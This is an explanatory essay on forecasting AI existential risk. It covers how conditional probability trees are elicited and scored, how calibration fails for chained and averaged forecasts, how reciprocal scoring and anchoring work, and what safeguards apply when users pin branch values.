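The first of these is mostly about dates. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median worried participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of very bad outcomes, such as a collapse in wellbeing, the worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. Much of the 170-fold disagreement about this century disappears when the root has a later deadline and a broader definition, so two people comparing trees would benefit from trying a different root before they argue about the branches.

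The two groups also wanted different evidence. The worried group's best questions concerned progress on alignment, while the sceptics' concerned lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Economic effects and most measures of AI progress were poor cruxes for both. One of the better cruxes was whether others in a forecaster's own group would change their minds. That may be reasonable, since well-informed peers are a source of evidence, but it can also keep a whole group from changing its view if everyone waits for someone else to do so first.

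Some of the disagreement comes from starting points that are not branches in any tree. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. These starting points affect every branch, which may be why learning the answer to any single question would do so little to narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates.

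### When an expert rejects the calculated number

None of these exercises let forecasters fix the value of a branch, and they differed in how they handled conflicts between an overall estimate and the estimates for its parts. In the main conditional-trees survey, forecasters gave the overall estimate first, and their other answers had to fit it. In the sixteen-scenario survey, the total was calculated from the parts, so a forecaster who disliked it had to change a scenario's weight or risk. Good Judgment and Open Philanthropy collected both an overall estimate and the figure implied by the parts, and published them side by side. This is the most informative choice because only it lets readers see that Kokotajlo's overall judgment was 65% while his chain of probabilities gave 44%.

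Some formal risk models combine estimates from several experts. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, each simulated run takes all its inputs from one expert. If an expert overrode an intermediate value in a model like that, the override should apply only to the runs that use the same expert's other estimates. Applying it to every run would set the branch to that value even for experts who never agreed to it.

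Collecting such estimates takes a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues suggested that language models might do some of it. That idea has become more practical. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that an AI system now outranks superforecasters on questions from prediction markets. On questions generated from datasets, 17 entries rank above them on a preliminary leaderboard. Those questions resolve soon enough to score. Models have no such track record in estimating how much a 2030 event should change the chance of extinction by 2100, and Reber and colleagues found that models were poor at naming even their own cruxes.

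## Can a tree's final number be shown to be well calibrated?

Nobody can show directly that a tree's final number is well calibrated, because calibration is a property of many forecasts and the final number forecasts a single event, perhaps decades away. In the worked tree, that number is 10.1% without the pin and 15.2% with it. To tell which is right by the usual statistical standards (5% significance and 80% power), we would have to observe about 300 unrelated cases of the same kind. We will observe at most one, and if the outcome is human extinction, nobody will be able to check the forecast.

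### What a score rewards

The Brier score, the squared error of a forecast, is 0 for a perfect forecast and always 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. Forecasting tournaments use scores like this because honest answers do best. If a person believes the probability is p but reports r, she should expect a penalty of:

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

She can't do anything about p(1 − p), and (r − p)² is zero only if she reports what she believes.

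This doesn't work for extinction, because anyone around to calculate the score already knows that the event didn't happen. The penalty is then r², which is lowest for a forecast of 0%. Thirty years from now, a survivor who had said 0.01% would score better than one who had said 10.1%, even if the risk had in fact been high.

### Which parts of a tree resolve?

Some trees have parts that people can score much sooner. The forecasting site Metaculus has hosted the root question from the conditional-trees study by McCaslin and colleagues since August 2024, along with four of the most informative nearer-term indicators. The series also has four pairs of conditional questions that link the indicators to the root. Forecasters will learn how accurate their indicator forecasts were long before the series closes in July 2100.

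Herrington's map is harder to score. Its first split is on whether AI makes the catastrophe more likely, and checking this would require comparing our world with one that had no AI. A user who chooses a danger that resolves soon, such as a bioweapon attack within five years, can score the root but still can't score the weight on that first split.

A further problem is that a conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition is met. In an example from Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023), forecasters gave a 56% chance that the value of Google's parent company would fall below $1 trillion if Microsoft's search engine, Bing, reached a 5% market share, and a 44% chance if it didn't. If Bing falls short and the company's value drops anyway, the site scores only the 44% forecast, which would have a Brier penalty of 0.31, and nobody can check whether the 56% forecast was good.

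The conditional forecasts that matter most in an AI-risk tree are often the least likely to resolve. The superforecaster who put extinction at 10% if AI systems were stopping many people from voting or travelling by 2030 gave that condition only a 0.5% chance, so by their own estimate there is a 99.5% chance that nobody will ever score the 10%. Forecasters also have little incentive under a scoring rule to think hard about such a number, because the expected penalty for a careless answer is proportional to the probability of the condition.

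### Does a good record on short questions help?

People who forecast the next few years well may not be reliable about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examined a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions. On the 38 questions with known outcomes, it found no significant correlation between a person's accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks. This is weak evidence that no link exists, because the groups of participants barely differed in accuracy and 38 questions leave a lot of room for luck.

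The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI itself. Across four measures of AI progress, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and the superforecasters 9.7%. The superforecasters had also given a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which one did that July. These results are only weak evidence that the experts' higher estimates of AI risk are also better. The worried and sceptical forecasters in the adversarial collaboration already agreed that very capable AI would probably arrive by 2100, but they disagreed about what it would do afterwards.

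People who disagree strongly about the long run may agree about the short run. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that strong proponents of AI risk in the same tournament made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. If two people make the same short-range forecasts, their scores on those forecasts can't show whose long-range forecast is better.

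Old long-range forecasts don't offer much of a track record either. Open Philanthropy found that forecasters had rarely put numbers on their confidence, and that most forecasts had no simple baseline to compare them with.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Reciprocal scoring avoids the wait by rewarding people for predicting one another's forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a version in which organisers divide accurate forecasters into two separate teams. Each forecaster earns more the closer she comes to the other team's median. If she expects the other team to research the question and answer honestly, she can best predict their answer by estimating the truth as well as she can.

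One problem with this method is that forecasters can be rewarded for any answer they all expect each other to give. Suppose an organiser asks Anna, Bob and Charlie how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and pays them only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, and none of them would gain by being the only one to change. Karger and colleagues suggest including people who are known to work hard. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the research, they have to do it too to match her answer.

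The method worked well on questions with known answers. In an experiment with 1,284 people recruited online, one group competed for prizes based on accuracy, another competed to match a panel of superforecasters, and a third knew that prizes would be awarded at random. All three groups forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, less than a month ahead. The table gives each group's median error, in standard deviations from the random-prize group's average. Lower is better.

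| Prizes for | Error of the central forecast | Error of the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Matching the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Nothing (random draw) | −0.34 | −0.32 |

In August 2020, Karger and colleagues tried reciprocal scoring on questions that could never resolve, such as how many American lives an immediate national mask mandate would save. Two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters ranked 13 policies without contact with each other, and their rankings were very similar (a correlation of 0.83). But people who agree closely on one part of a problem can still be badly wrong about another. The forecasters' median estimate of total COVID-19 deaths in the United States was 280,000 for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021, while the real figures were nearly 379,000 for 2020 and nearly 317,000 for just the first nine months of 2021.

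The incentives weren't perfect either. Of the 19 participants who completed a survey afterwards, seven admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their true beliefs, though they put the average difference at only 15%. Forecasters might do this because they think the other team is biased, or because they know something the other team doesn't. They might also save themselves work, or agree on answers with a friend on the other team.

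In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose using two teams of forecasters for long-range questions. Each forecaster would answer the question and also predict the other team's answer, which would give her feedback within days. Karger et al. acknowledge that the two teams may give similar answers because they share a misconception.

For AI risk, the choice of panel could decide the result. Suppose a user believes her estimate of 15.2% but knows that a panel of superforecasters will give about 1%. She'll score best by predicting 1%, and her score will show that she knows what superforecasters think, not whether she knows how dangerous AI is. Even predicting what others will forecast seems difficult. In the 2022 tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

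### Calibrated parts, uncalibrated total

Even if we could score every step of a chain and found the forecaster perfectly calibrated, her total could still be wrong. Suppose she forecasts 100 different two-step chains and gives every step a 50% chance.

| | Second step happens | Second step doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| **First step happens** | 45 chains | 5 chains |
| **First step doesn't happen** | 5 chains | 45 chains |

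The first step happens in 50 of the 100 chains, and so does the second, just as she said. But both happen together in 45 chains, so if she multiplies 50% by 50%, she will give a 25% chance to an outcome that happens 45% of the time. She should instead multiply 50% by the probability of the second step given the first, which is 45 out of 50, or 90%.

Scoring the second step only when the first one happened, as Metaculus does, would reveal this mistake quickly, because 90% of the events she had called 50% likely would happen. Scoring the steps separately would never reveal it. Metaculus's rule leaves many conditional forecasts without a score, but it is the right way to test the ones that do resolve.

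Averaging a group's forecasts can also produce a poorly calibrated number, even if each member is well calibrated. Suppose an event starts out 50% likely, and two forecasters each find a separate piece of evidence that is four times as likely if the event will happen than if it won't. Each of them correctly says 80%. Together, the two pieces of evidence make the odds 16 to 1, or 94%, but the average forecast is still 80%. According to *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), Hora proved in 2004 that any weighted average of two different calibrated forecasts of a quantity is uncalibrated. Averaging can still help if the individual forecasters are overconfident, as *Forecast combinations* (2022) points out, because it makes the result less extreme. This problem doesn't apply to the averaging inside a mixture tree, which combines one person's risk estimates for different possible worlds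 instead of different people's opinions about the same world.

### Working backwards from a number

A user may well have a p(doom) in mind before she opens the map. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists several she could have picked up, including about 20% from Elon Musk and 10–20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who says anyone giving such numbers is "just making a wild guess."

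Suppose she starts with an estimate of 15%, the middle of Hinton's range, but her tree gives 10.1%. In the section on uncertainty, she gave ranges to three of her inputs, and those ranges produced roots from 6.2% to 15.0%. She can therefore move the sliders until the tree gives 15% without entering any value she considers unreasonable. If she had started with 7%, she could have reached that too. Pinning the single-AI branch at 29.5% is an even quicker way to get 15%. Whichever method she uses, matching the tree to her original estimate gives her no new reason to believe it.

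She may be acting in good faith. In *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, Holyoak and Simon (1999) had students rate separate arguments, decide a complex legal case that included them, and then rate them again. The ratings had shifted to fit the verdict. As Simon et al. (2004) describe the result, arguments for the chosen side grew stronger and those for the other side grew weaker. Similarly, someone who has settled on a final number of 15% may come to believe that a 60% leaf is too low.

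Seeing a number before making an estimate can also shift the estimate toward that number, an effect known as anchoring. *Anchoring and Adjustment*, by Plous, describes the closest experiment to p(doom), which surveyed more than 2,000 people between 1985 and 1987. Some were asked whether the chance of a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union was above or below 1%, and others whether it was above or below 90% or 99%. They then gave their own estimates. Compared with people who had seen no number, those who had seen the low number gave lower estimates, and those who had seen a high one gave higher estimates. The effect didn't seem to depend on how familiar people were with nuclear issues or how worried they were.

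The map's preset worldviews of famous people could have the same effect. *Fooling with facts* (2019) found that a hint in an online forecasting game moved players' answers further when it appeared as a prediction by a member of the game's team than when it was factual information. The predictions were made up. A user who wants to compare her estimate with Yampolskiy's or LeCun's would do better to fill in her own tree first.

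Petillo wouldn't object to a user who starts from 15% and sets the branches to produce it. *It's dangerous to calculate p(doom) alone! Take this* calls probability calculation a tool for "expression, not evidence", and says the purpose isn't to "cloak one's beliefs in the authority of math". That seems right, and a tree fitted to 15% can still show other people how the user would explain that number. But she would be wrong to cite the detailed model as separate support for her belief in 15%.

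### Safeguards

No known experiment has tested safeguards on AI-risk trees, so the case for each safeguard rests on arithmetic or on research into other kinds of judgment.

If a user writes down her estimates for the root and any branch she might pin before she opens the tool, those estimates stay independent of the calculated ones. The same step keeps them independent when she checks her tree for coherence. But her direct estimates may then anchor the values she gives the leaves. Waiting a few days before filling in the tree might help.

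A user of the map can avoid seeing the root's value while she chooses her inputs by writing all nine numbers on paper before typing any in. Anchoring is hard to resist once a number is in view. Plous reports that rewards for accuracy seldom reduce it and that people often don't notice it. In one study, estate agents' valuations of a house moved with its listed price, but only about one in ten mentioned that price among their main considerations.

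Hiding the root is compatible with the usual advice to give forecasters feedback. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021) reports that some researchers consider feedback and accountability the best remedy for biased judgments. Feedback about whether earlier forecasts came true is very different from a display of what the current ones add up to. The display helps a forecaster catch slips, such as typing 80% instead of 8%, but it can do that just as well after she has finished.

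Entering ranges may also weaken an anchor. Holm, Samahita and colleagues (2024), in *Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions*, had 732 people estimate hotel prices in Rome. Some first saw a low or a high price, and a control group saw neither. The anchors moved a single estimate of the average 2.4 times as far as they moved the average of a full distribution. But the anchors also made the distributions narrower than the control group's, so a user who has already seen a famous p(doom) may enter ranges that are too narrow.

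Recording a reason for each fixed branch value may make a tree's final estimate more accurate. The best evidence comes from business forecasting, where people often overrule a computer's predictions. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies and concluded that staff adjusted the statistical forecasts too often. *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* describes an experiment on how to discourage such adjustments. Forecasts became more accurate when people had to record a reason for each change, and also when they had to explicitly request a change.

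The comparison with pins is imperfect because a sales forecast comes from real data, while the value calculated for a branch comes from the user's own guesses. Overruling that value may therefore not be a mistake. Still, having to write down a reason, such as "I think the map misses wars started to stop an AI project", would force the user to notice whether she has one.

*Against Your Better Judgment*, which surveyed 149 forecasters, also recommends checking how adjustments turned out. The user can't do this for an existential catastrophe, but she could build small trees for questions that resolve within months, such as whether a certain AI law will pass. If she records each root with and without her pins, after 50 or so trees she can compare the two sets of Brier scores to see whether her pins tend to help on ordinary questions.

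**A report should give the root's value both with the pins on and with all of them off.** The triangle on a pinned node makes this easy on Herrington's map. Suppose she has also pinned the internal-model branch, which lies below the single-AI branch, at 40%. The lower pin has no effect while the upper one is on. If she releases only the upper pin, the root becomes 16.5%, and someone could mistake that for the result of her leaves when it still depends on the lower pin.

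**The tree needs revisiting when something resolves.** The commenter who pinned the AI-driven branch at 29.5% gave a treaty against dangerous AI a 30% chance, and estimated the branch at 5% with a treaty and 40% without one. With the worked tree's other numbers, her root is 18.5%. If governments sign the treaty, the pin should fall to 5% and the root to 3.8%. If the talks collapse for good, the pin should rise to 40% and the root to 24.8%. The map will keep showing 18.5% until she changes the pin, so her log should list the events that would make the pin out of date.
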